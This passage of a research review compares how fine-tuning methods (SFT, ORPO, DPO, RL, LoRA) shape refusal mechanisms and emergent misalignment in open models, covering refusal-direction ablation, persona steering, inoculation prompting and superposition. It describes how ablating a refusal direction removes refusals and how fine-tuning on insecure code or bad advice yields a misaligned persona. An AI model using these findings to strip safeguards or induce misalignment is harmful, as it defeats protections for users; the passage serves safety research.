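ORPO had the lowest rate of harmful answers in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning SFT in Qwen on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error. An internal difference between an SFT model and an ORPO model might therefore reflect how well each learned to refuse rather than the loss itself.

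Nguyen and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. SFT, ORPO and reasoning SFT all moved the direction away from the base model's and away from one another. But in every model family, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma, the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers.

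Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both the training method and the data reshape refusal, but their result is better evidence for the effect of data. Reasoning SFT uses the same loss as ordinary SFT and differs only in the text of the answers, while the models that resemble each other were trained with different losses on similar answers. ORPO is also a weak test of preference optimisation, because it keeps the full SFT loss and adds a preference term, which Nguyen and colleagues weighted at only 0.1.

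The layer profiles divide the training methods in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues measured the distance between the average states on harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the typical size of a state at that layer. After SFT and ORPO, this distance peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama and 22 to 30 of Qwen, then declined. After reasoning SFT, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. This may be because a model that reasons first can leave the decision until after the prompt. Gemma was an exception, because its ORPO version had an unusually large distance in the late layers.

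### From attention heads to MLP blocks

To find the components that cause refusal, Nguyen and colleagues patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. If $\mathcal L$ is the model's preference for its likeliest refusal token over its likeliest compliance token, the effect of a patch is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathcal L(\text{patched}) - \mathcal L(\text{harmful})}{\mathcal L(\text{harmless}) - \mathcal L(\text{harmful})}.$$

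A value of 1 means that the patch shifts this preference all the way to its value on the harmless prompt. A negative value means that the component was working against refusal. Whole-layer patches had their largest effects late in the network in all nine models. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the MLP blocks and a shortlist of heads in the five most influential layers:

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
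|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Head 25 of layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | MLP of layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma | Similar effects in all tested components | MLPs of layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25); heads near zero | Similar effects in all tested components |
| Qwen | MLP blocks in the top layers support refusal | MLP of layer 31 opposes refusal (−0.36) | MLP of layer 32 (+0.48); strongest head +0.19 |

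In Llama, the largest effects moved from a head to MLP blocks. Head 25 mattered less after reasoning SFT (−0.20) and less again after ORPO (−0.15). This head opposes refusal, so removing it should make the SFT model refuse more rather than switch refusal off. The shift therefore doesn't show that a compact SFT mechanism gave way to a diffuse ORPO one.

Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions look more diffuse than their reasoning counterpart. Their tested components all had effects between +0.24 and +0.47, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as uniform and redundant encoding. The measurements support "uniform" better than "redundant". If the components were interchangeable backups, replacing one would change little, but effects of this size suggest that each contributes something the others do not fully supply.

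Qwen relied mainly on MLP blocks under all three methods, so the shift in Llama is not a general effect of ORPO. Reasoning SFT produced the most consistent pattern, with a few strong MLP effects in every family. This pattern came from a change in the answers.

Noise could account for some of these differences. Nguyen and colleagues held the random seed fixed, so the study can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the seed. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They also didn't remove components cumulatively until most refusals disappeared, so the study shows where the largest effects are but not how compact each mechanism is.

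### The three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should have three properties. Refusal should not depend on a few components, steering a model toward refusal should not damage its other abilities, and small targeted edits should be able to correct mistakes. They report that none of the methods they studied achieves all three.

Adding the refusal direction clearly damaged Llama's other abilities. Its accuracy on 200 knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero in the SFT model, from 31.5% to 4.0% in the reasoning SFT model, and from 28.5% to zero in the ORPO model. Gemma's accuracy changed by no more than about four points under all three methods. Qwen's held up when Nguyen and colleagues steered the layers with the largest patching effects, but fell sharply when they steered the layers with the strongest refusal signal.

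Steering those strong-signal layers nonetheless reduced harmful answers more than steering the layers with the largest patching effects, so patching does not always identify the best layers to steer. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, the rate of harmful answers fell by 18.8 percentage points when the strong-signal layers were steered, compared with 5.8 points for the layers with the largest patching effects. In Qwen after SFT, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

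Steering a single head worked poorly wherever Nguyen and colleagues tried it. In Gemma after SFT, it barely reduced harmful answers. In Llama after SFT, steering head 25 made the model repeat the question or a single token. They didn't try it in Qwen, whose heads had little effect on refusal.

The trade-off is less firmly established than these results. If many components contribute to refusal, editing one of them will achieve little, so the tension between the first property and the third is close to true by definition. Nguyen and colleagues also criticize two of the methods on other grounds. They fault reasoning SFT for the cost of its longer answers, which is not one of the three properties, and Gemma's ORPO version for refusing too many harmless prompts, although steering left its knowledge scores intact. Steering away from refusal reduced those mistaken refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%,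 with only a marginal increase in harmful answers. The evidence for the trade-off comes from nine models of similar size and does not rule out a better method.

### The same answers under a different loss

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) isolates the effect of the loss much better, though for a more unusual behaviour. Its experiments add a direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the rate of "yes" answers with an injection minus the rate without one, so a model that always says yes scores zero.

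The released checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B gave the first hint. The SFT checkpoint scored −11.5 points, meaning that it reported an injected thought more often when there was none. The DPO checkpoint scored +9.8. The developers had used different data for the two stages, so the researchers fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint again with LoRA, using 5,000 preference pairs and changing the loss:

| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Detection minus false alarms (points) | Detected and correctly named the concept |
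|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another contrastive loss, with a drift penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO, shuffled control | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the better answers, with a drift penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the worse answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO, reversed control | −21.8 | 1.0% |

SFT on the better answers left the model about where it had started, while DPO moved it by 26 points. The gain required a contrast between answers, since SFT on either half of the pairs failed. The shuffled and reversed controls show that the contrast also had to favour the right answer. The drift penalty can't be the cause, because adding it to SFT didn't help. The subject of the data didn't matter much either. Removing any one domain left a score of at least +8.3, and each domain alone produced a positive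 score.

Changing the loss made a large difference here, even with the same prompts and preferred answers. Part of the difference is that the DPO checkpoint had a better default, raising almost no false alarms while the SFT checkpoint raised many. The share of injections that a model both detected and named correctly differed much less, at 7.0% after DPO and 4.6% after SFT on the preferred answers.

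The study traced the mechanism in another model, Gemma3-27B. Features soon after the injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". This circuit is absent from the base model. More than one direction carries the signal. For concepts that the model usually detected, replacing the part of the injected vector along the main direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing only the rest of the vector lowered it to 44.4%. No comparable SFT model could do the task, so these results can't show that DPO builds a more diffuse mechanism than SFT.

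When the researchers ablated the refusal direction in the Gemma chat model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would hide an ability that other parts of training had created. If models trained with different losses behave differently, the cause could therefore be what they suppress as well as what they have learned to compute.

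### Sparse updates after reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning is the hardest case to judge, because most of the evidence concerns weights and outputs rather than internal mechanisms. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0% of weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

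Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO, ORPO and other methods that do not sample new answers as reinforcement learning. Averaging their figures separately gives 86% unchanged weights for the six models trained with these offline methods and 78% for the four trained online, so online sampling does not explain the sparsity. They also found sparse updates after SFT on selected answers that the model had written itself. They conjecture that updates are sparse when the training text is close to what the model would already produce.

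Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and only the small rescaling layers hardly changed. To test whether training only the changed weights was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an online method called PRIME, and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the models from the first runs, and their weights matched those models' weights in 94.0% of cases for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

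The updates were also nearly full-rank, with average ranks of 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. Sparsity and low rank are different properties. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing one weight in each row and each column alters only 0.02% of the weights but gives the update full rank, while a rank-1 update can alter all 16.8 million weights.

Some directions in a full-rank update may be too small to matter. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and still recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The improvement is therefore much more concentrated than "nearly full-rank" suggests. It still doesn't come down to one activation direction for the whole model, because the experiment kept a separate direction for each of the hundreds of matrices.

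### Does numerical precision explain the sparsity?

Rounding accounts for much of it. Models commonly run in the 16-bit format BF16, which has about eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears when the weight is rounded. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a typical Adam step moves it by about 0.000003, so the weight needs about 26 steps in the same direction.

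In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured how many weights changed at each step as they trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics with GRPO. About 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights did not change because most updates were too small. A separate 32-bit copy of the weights stores these small updates, which can add up to a change in the rounded weights many steps later. Miahi and Belilovsky also report a finding from *RL's Razor* (2025) that this sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit precision throughout.

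Rounding alone doesn't explain why SFT and reinforcement learning differ, since both commonly use BF16. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the comparison with a measure that allows for the format's uneven spacing and still found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. The learning rate is a likely reason, because developers usually set it higher for SFT. In the GRPO experiments by Miahi and Belilovsky, rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made training unstable.

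The sparsity therefore seems to come from making many small changes in a coarse number format, not from selecting a small circuit. This would also make Mukherjee and colleagues' freezing experiment less surprising, because weights whose rounded values did not change could have contributed little to the finished model. A fairer test would run SFT and GRPO at the same learning rate in 32-bit precision and compare the size of the weight changes instead of counting exact zeros.

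### Small changes in the output

Online reinforcement learning also changes a model's predictions at fewer positions in a text than SFT does. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team had the trained models solve competition mathematics problems, then compared their next-token predictions with the original model's at each position in the solutions. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more constrained method called SimpleRL. SFT changed the predictions at far more positions, spread throughout the answer.

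The few changes affected accuracy. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the original model's solutions as it wrote them raised accuracy toward the trained model's. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed the gain. At the positions that changed most, training mainly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible and rarely introduced new ones, as one would expect from a method that reweights the model's own samples.

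Fine-tuning can change only a few output tokens even when it changes many components inside the model. Suppose 20 attention heads each add a little to the score of the better of two ways to begin a solution. Adjusting all 20 slightly could change which one the model chooses and leave the rest of the text as it was. Conversely, a single direction in the model's activations that makes the tone more formal could change the predictions at almost every position.

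### Is SFT compact and RLHF diffuse?

The best direct evidence points against a rule that preference training makes refusal diffuse. In Labunets' OLMo-2 checkpoints, ablating one direction removed more refusals after DPO and after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone, though differences in the data may explain this. Arditi and colleagues' success in ablating single directions in preference-trained models also counts against the rule.

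The study by Nguyen and colleagues partly supports the rule in only one of three model families. In Llama, the largest effects were spread more widely after ORPO than after SFT. In Gemma they were evenly spread after both, and in Qwen they came mainly from MLP blocks after both. Even in Llama, the most prominent SFT component opposed refusal. The study also does not cover RLHF in its original form, and much of a finished RLHF model's mechanism may come from the earlier SFT stage.

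The sparsity results can't support either the rule or its opposite, because small changes to nearly every weight matrix can alter hundreds of heads and MLP blocks at once or strengthen a single direction they all write to.

Researchers could test this by further training copies of one SFT checkpoint with SFT, DPO and GRPO, using the same prompts and several seeds, until all the copies refused equally often. They would then ablate each copy's own best directions, one after another, until 80% of its refusals were gone. They would also train another set of copies with SFT on refusals sampled from the starting checkpoint. If those copies resembled the GRPO models more than they resembled the ordinary SFT models, the source of the answers would matter more than the loss.

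## Does it matter which weights are allowed to change?

Nadaf's misaligned models were fine-tuned with LoRA, while Nguyen and colleagues trained every weight of their refusal models. Developers choose between the two methods mostly on cost, but the choice also limits which solutions training can reach. If the choice of method changes the mechanism, findings about models fine-tuned one way may not hold for models fine-tuned the other way.

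### What the rank limits

For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, full fine-tuning trains $mn$ numbers and LoRA at rank $r$ trains $mr + rn$. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has an internal state of 5,120 dimensions. A matrix that maps this state to another vector of the same length has 26.2 million weights. LoRA trains 327,680 numbers for it at rank 32 and 10,240 at rank 1.

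The adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ to the matrix's output for an input $x$. Since $Ax$ has only $r$ entries, the addition can depend on at most $r$ independent features of the input, and it is always a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$. At rank 1, the adapter adds the same vector every time and varies only its size and sign. This limit applies to each matrix separately. Developers usually put adapters on hundreds of matrices, so a low-rank fine-tune can still produce a diffuse mechanism.

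*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods change the weights differently. It compared the strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. LoRA introduced strong new vectors, called intruder dimensions, that were nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at a rank of 2,048. In one model trained on mathematics, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and undid a third of the damage to the model's earlier abilities. The intruders therefore affected forgetting more than performance on the new task.

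### Insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B

The most detailed comparison of behaviour and activations comes from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code, using rank-32 LoRA for some copies and full fine-tuning for others, with the same prompts, batch size and number of steps. They then asked each copy the eight standard questions 100 times each, and counted the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned. They repeated the comparison with bad medical advice:

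| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures pool four seeds, and the medical figures come from one. With a fifth seed included, four of the five LoRA runs on insecure code gave 2.9 to 5.5% misaligned answers, and the other gave 0.1%. No full fine-tuning run exceeded 0.8%. In the base model, which had no chat training, LoRA also produced more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning, though at lower rates.

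Drake and Eberstadt also measured which way each fine-tune moved the model's internal state. Their persona direction is the average state on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones, taken from LoRA models trained on insecure code. They ran the models on two sets of text: the answers from which they had calculated the direction, and the original model's answers to 20 unrelated questions. The table gives the cosine between the persona direction and the average change in the internal state, for one seed:

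| Method, insecure code | Answers used to find the direction | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the first set, LoRA moved the model toward the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On the second, every fine-tune moved it away, and full fine-tuning moved it furthest. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the direction in which each one moved the model. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona by nearly the same amount, so the insecure code did not cause that movement.

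The direction may be biased towards LoRA because it came from LoRA models. LoRA's weight changes were concentrated along it at 3.7 times the level expected by chance. When Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona direction without using any fine-tuned model, the concentration along it was at most 1.5 times chance for every fine-tune. Adding this second direction to untrained copies still caused misalignment, so it was a real persona direction, but the LoRA updates did not follow it closely.

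### How much of the contrast is due to the method?

In the main experiment, full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate of LoRA and ran on different hardware with different training software. Drake and Eberstadt therefore trained LoRA again through the full fine-tuning script at the same learning rate. The LoRA model still gave 3.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning, so the software and the nominal learning rate don't explain the difference.

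A bigger problem is that the fully fine-tuned model answered most of the questions in code. Only 87 of its 800 answers in one run were coherent prose, and only coherent prose could count as misaligned. Restricting the comparison to those answers shrinks the gap:

| Method | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0% (task not learned) | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | – | 10.9% | – |
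| LoRA, rank 32 | – | 6.6% | – |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 1.6% | – |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, misalignment falls steadily as the rank rises, and full fine-tuning produces slightly less than rank 64. Those two settings gave only seven and ten misaligned answers, respectively, so they may not differ. The table looks more like a gradual scale than a sharp divide between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The learning rate also matters, since rank 64 at the lowest rate produced more misalignment than rank 32 at the middle one. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe the trend within LoRA as a joint effect of rank and learning rate.

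More training doesn't fully explain why some of these methods caused less misalignment than others. Rank-64 adapters reached a lower training loss than rank-1 adapters and caused less misalignment, as one would expect if misalignment appeared early and further training removed it. But full fine-tuning caused the least misalignment, even though it ended with a higher loss than LoRA in the matched comparison.

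There is little evidence yet that the contrast holds in other models. In a single-seed test on the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B, 16 of 400 answers were misaligned after LoRA and one of 160 after full fine-tuning. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA on insecure code made at most about 2% of answers misaligned at any rank, so full fine-tuning could hardly lower the rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used rank-32 LoRA to train eight newer open models on insecure code, and their average misalignment rate on the same eight questions was 0.00.

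### Why medical advice spreads either way

Full fine-tuning produced broad misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice but not when it was insecure code, although both are harmful. Drake and Eberstadt tested several explanations for the difference.

One is that the advice is more openly harmful. They had the training answers rated for how explicit the harm was and fully fine-tuned models on two more datasets:

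| Training data | Explicitness of harm (0–100) | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

Among the three kinds of advice, the more explicit the harm, the less the misalignment spread, so explicitness can't be the main cause.

Another possibility is that full fine-tuning changes the weights too much. Drake and Eberstadt penalized large weight changes, and misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength. This test is weak because even the mildest penalty cut insecure answers to coding requests from 9.9% to 1.1%, so the models had hardly learned the behavior that was expected to make them misaligned.

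There is better evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning first strengthens the persona and then suppresses it. Misalignment was at most 0.8% at every checkpoint from step 11 onward, including step 11 itself, when most answers were still prose. Keeping only the strongest directions of each weight update might have exposed an early movement toward the persona beneath later corrections, but the movement was away from the persona however many directions were kept.

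The paper's explanation combines two factors. Representational distance is how far the natural solution to the training task lies from the broadly misaligned region of the model's states, and capacity is how freely the training method can build a separate solution. The solution for bad medical advice lies close to that region, so any method that learns it moves the model there. The solution for insecure code lies further away. Full fine-tuning can build it separately, but a low-rank adapter has less capacity, so it strengthens a persona the model already has instead.

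Suppose insecure code involves 40 kinds of flaw, each needing its own direction, and a single "careless author" direction makes all 40 somewhat more likely. A rank-1 adapter in one matrix can lower the loss most by using the careless-author direction. An unrestricted update can learn the 40 flaws separately, and adding the careless-author direction then barely lowers the loss further.

The later experiment confirmed the account's prediction that bad medical advice would also spread under LoRA. Measurements of the training loss give the account some further support. In the original model, moving the internal state toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning on that code, the slope was −0.004, so the persona no longer helped. But the original model's slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the initial benefit did not depend on the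 code being insecure.

After full fine-tuning, the four datasets also ranked in the same order by the size of this slope as by misalignment rate. This result is weaker as a prediction, because Drake and Eberstadt measured the slopes in the finished models, and we would expect a model that has become misaligned to depend on the persona.

Nobody has a good way to measure distance yet. The geometric measure that Drake and Eberstadt tried barely separated medical advice from code. They suggest that insecure code misaligns GPT-4o because the distance is shorter in that model, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Until someone can measure distance before training, the account can fit almost any result if one assumes a suitable distance.

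The experiments also provide little evidence about whether LoRA's mechanism is more compact. In the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating its own persona direction in the most effective group of layers cut misalignment by about half, from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction did nothing. Drake and Eberstadt did not run the same ablation on a LoRA model trained on the same advice, although both methods produced enough misalignment on that data for a fair comparison.

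### Pushing against the persona during training

If the persona carries the misalignment, pushing the model away from it during training might seem a good way to prevent the problem. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. They subtracted a fixed multiple of the persona direction from the internal state at three layers throughout training, then removed this steering before testing. Misalignment went up. The figures are averages over three seeds:

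| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5 to 19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Compensation would explain the increase. Suppose the model fits the medical data best when its state is 10 units along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4 units, training has to supply 14 to reach the same point. When the steering stops, all 14 remain. Compensation doesn't explain why random steering lowered misalignment.

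Drake and Eberstadt conclude more broadly that removing the persona works when it is a shortcut, as with insecure code, but backfires when it is part of a distributed solution, as with medical advice. They support the claim about shortcuts with a LoRA experiment on insecure code, in which they ablated the persona direction throughout training. Misalignment was 0.8 to 1.6% over three seeds, compared with 4.4 to 6.0% when they ablated a random direction. In the seed they report in detail, the model still wrote insecure code nearly as often as the control.

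However, subtraction and ablation are different interventions. If training adds an amount $c$ along the direction, subtracting $s$ leaves $c - s$, which training can restore by increasing $c$. Ablation leaves zero whatever $c$ is. The two experiments also used different fine-tuning methods, so the contrast may have nothing to do with the data. Nadaf ablated the persona subspace during LoRA training and eliminated the misalignment, which fits this simpler explanation. Repeating the medical experiment with ablation instead of subtraction would help settle the question.

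Preventative steering adds the persona direction during training. This supplies a shift that the weights would otherwise have to learn to fit the data, so they change less. The same effect explains why steering toward the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code did not create misalignment. The misalignment rate was 0.5% with or without steering. Drake and Eberstadt take this result as evidence that movement along one direction can't install broad misalignment, but training doesn't push the weights to learn a movement that steering already supplies.

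Preventative steering has so far only partly suppressed the traits it targets, and it has side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught them to make things up. The trait score was close to 100% without steering and still 70 to 95% at the strongest steering. The success rate of harmful requests fell much further, from 61–91% to 4–22%. This side effect was beneficial because the fine-tuning data had weakened refusal. With data that taught sycophancy, steering raised the success rate of harmful requests in the Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

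### Putting the behaviour in the prompt

Inoculation prompting elicits the bad behaviour through the prompt instead. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour or makes it legitimate, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining the training signal away. If a bad answer has a probability of 1% under the ordinary prompt, training it to near certainty raises its log-probability by about 4.6. If the added instruction already makes the answer 50% likely, the increase is only about 0.7, so training puts less pressure on the weights to encode a bad character.

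Inoculation prompting depends on the prompt eliciting the unwanted trait before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to do this, perhaps because the model refused. It also cites earlier evidence that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly inoculate better.

Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a security exercise that the user had asked for. With LoRA on Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from about 5% to none of 800 in each of three seeds, and the movement along the persona direction nearly disappeared. The models also learned less of the narrow task. About 10% of their coherent code was insecure, compared with 27% without inoculation.

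A model that shows no misalignment on ordinary questions may still have the mechanism that produces it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on answers the models had written themselves, or on answers that included reasoning, weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented token before the harmful fine-tuning and used it as the inoculation. Prompts that contained the token brought misalignment back, and prompts that negated it often did too.

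In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did, though the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Inoculation seems to attach the behaviour to a particular context, much as an unusual system prompt did in the models that Zhao and colleagues trained. Drake and Eberstadt did not test their inoculated models with such cues.

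### Training only some layers

Developers can also restrict training to part of the network. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) put LoRA adapters on only the early, middle or late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and taught it five kinds of thing. They tested whether the model learned each one, applied it to new cases, and avoided using it where it did not apply.

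| What the model had to learn | Best region for learning it | Accuracy, that region only | Accuracy, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| A new fact | Late | 52.1% | 89.6% |
| A rule for when to act in a certain way | Late | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| A rule of cause and effect | Middle | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| A procedure with several steps | Middle | 75.6% | 82.7% |

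The model learned best when all layers were trained, but this sometimes made it apply what it had learned too widely. After early-layer training, the model correctly avoided applying a new word in 68.0% of the cases where the word did not apply, compared with 39.7% after training all layers. However, what it learned through early-layer training carried over to new cases much less well. These patterns largely held when the restricted adapters had the same total number of trainable parameters as the all-layer adapter.

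Of the five, the rule for when to act is the closest to refusal, since both depend on recognising a condition. Late-layer training was slightly better at teaching the action, but middle-layer training was much better at teaching the model when to withhold it (85.8% compared with 64.2%). Two models trained on the same examples could therefore perform the action almost equally often when they should, but differ widely in how often they perform it when they shouldn't, purely because their adapters were in different layers.

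Adapters that leave out part of a network may also fail to change its behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B hardly became misaligned on any of the 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The paper suggests this is because 48 of the model's 64 layers pass information between tokens through a component that had no adapter. This can't be the whole reason, since the adapters covered the MLP blocks in every layer, and the paper cites earlier work that misaligned other models with a single rank-1 adapter.

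These results don't show where the mechanisms are, because later layers use an early adapter's output. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not ablate components to find out which ones the new behaviour used. When they repeated the experiments in four other models, most of the main contrasts between regions were in the same direction. But differences between the models accounted for 34% of the variation in the overall pattern, more than the 25% due to what the models were learning.

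## Do width, size and attention design matter?

In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, the choice of model explained more of the variation than what the model was learning. Models differ in several ways at once, including the width of the residual stream (its number of dimensions), the number of layers and attention heads, and how the heads share information. There are theoretical reasons to expect width to matter, but they don't settle whether wider models have more compact mechanisms. Most measurements are of abilities learned in pretraining, and they compare models that were also trained on different data.

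### Why features overlap less in wider models

A language model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. It does this by storing features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature.

Geometry determines how large the overlap typically is. Take a vector of length 1 and $m$ perpendicular axes. The vector's squared cosines with the axes add up to 1, so they average $1/m$. Two random directions therefore have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.016 at 4,096. Careful arrangement can't improve on this much. Among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared cosine of at least

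$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)},$$

which approaches $1/m$ when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, the interference on a single reading is typically about $\sqrt{50/m}$, or 0.26 at a width of 768 and 0.11 at 4,096.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this geometry to explain why larger models have lower loss. They trained a toy network to compress a long list of feature values into $m$ numbers and then recover the list. By changing how strongly training shrank the weights, they could make the network represent nearly all the features or only the most common ones. In the first case, which they call strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/m$ unless a few features were much more common than the rest. In the second, the loss came mainly from the features the network left out, so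 how the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were.

Liu and colleagues then examined open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each vocabulary token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token vectors was roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, so doubling the width would cut that part by about 47%. The wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit doesn't show that width alone caused the improvement.

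A toy network can also be too narrow to represent every feature. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks gave some features a direction and dropped the rest, even though all the features were equally important. As the width increased, the number of represented features rose continuously until the network represented them all.

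The transition happens because the two options have different costs. If $E$ of $n$ features are active on average, the loss per feature in this setup is approximately

$$\text{dropped: } \frac{4E}{3n}, \qquad \text{represented: } \frac{2E^2}{3mn}\log\frac{n}{E}.$$

Only the second source of loss falls as the width $m$ grows, so the network represents every feature once $m$ passes a critical value proportional to $E\log(n/E)$. Doubling the number of active features $E$ from 50 to 100 raises that value by about 74%. When some features are rarer than others, the network represents the rare ones last.

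### What width predicts about compactness

The most direct prediction is that removing a refusal direction should do less damage to unrelated features in a wider model. Ablating a direction removes a share of every feature that overlaps with it, and the typical squared overlap is $1/m$ in a model of width $m$. The ablation would not necessarily be more effective at stopping refusals.

Greater width could make refusal either more compact or more diffuse. A narrow model may have no direction for a rare subject, such as an obscure poison, so fine-tuning would have to build the refusal from several neighbouring features, whereas a wider model could use a single direction. But a wider model can also hold several refusal directions, including backups, with little interference between them. In larger models, Wollschläger and colleagues found higher-dimensional refusal cones and Frank found weaker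 effects from single heads, though neither compared models that differed only in width.

A behaviour can also be spread over more components while still depending on a single direction. Suppose the units of an MLP block share equally in a shift of 10 along the refusal direction. With 1,000 units, each supplies 0.01, and removing ten of them takes away 1% of the shift. With 10,000 units, each supplies 0.001, and removing ten takes away 0.1%. In a very wide network, fine-tuning could add a new behaviour while barely changing any single unit, and ablating one direction would still remove the behaviour.

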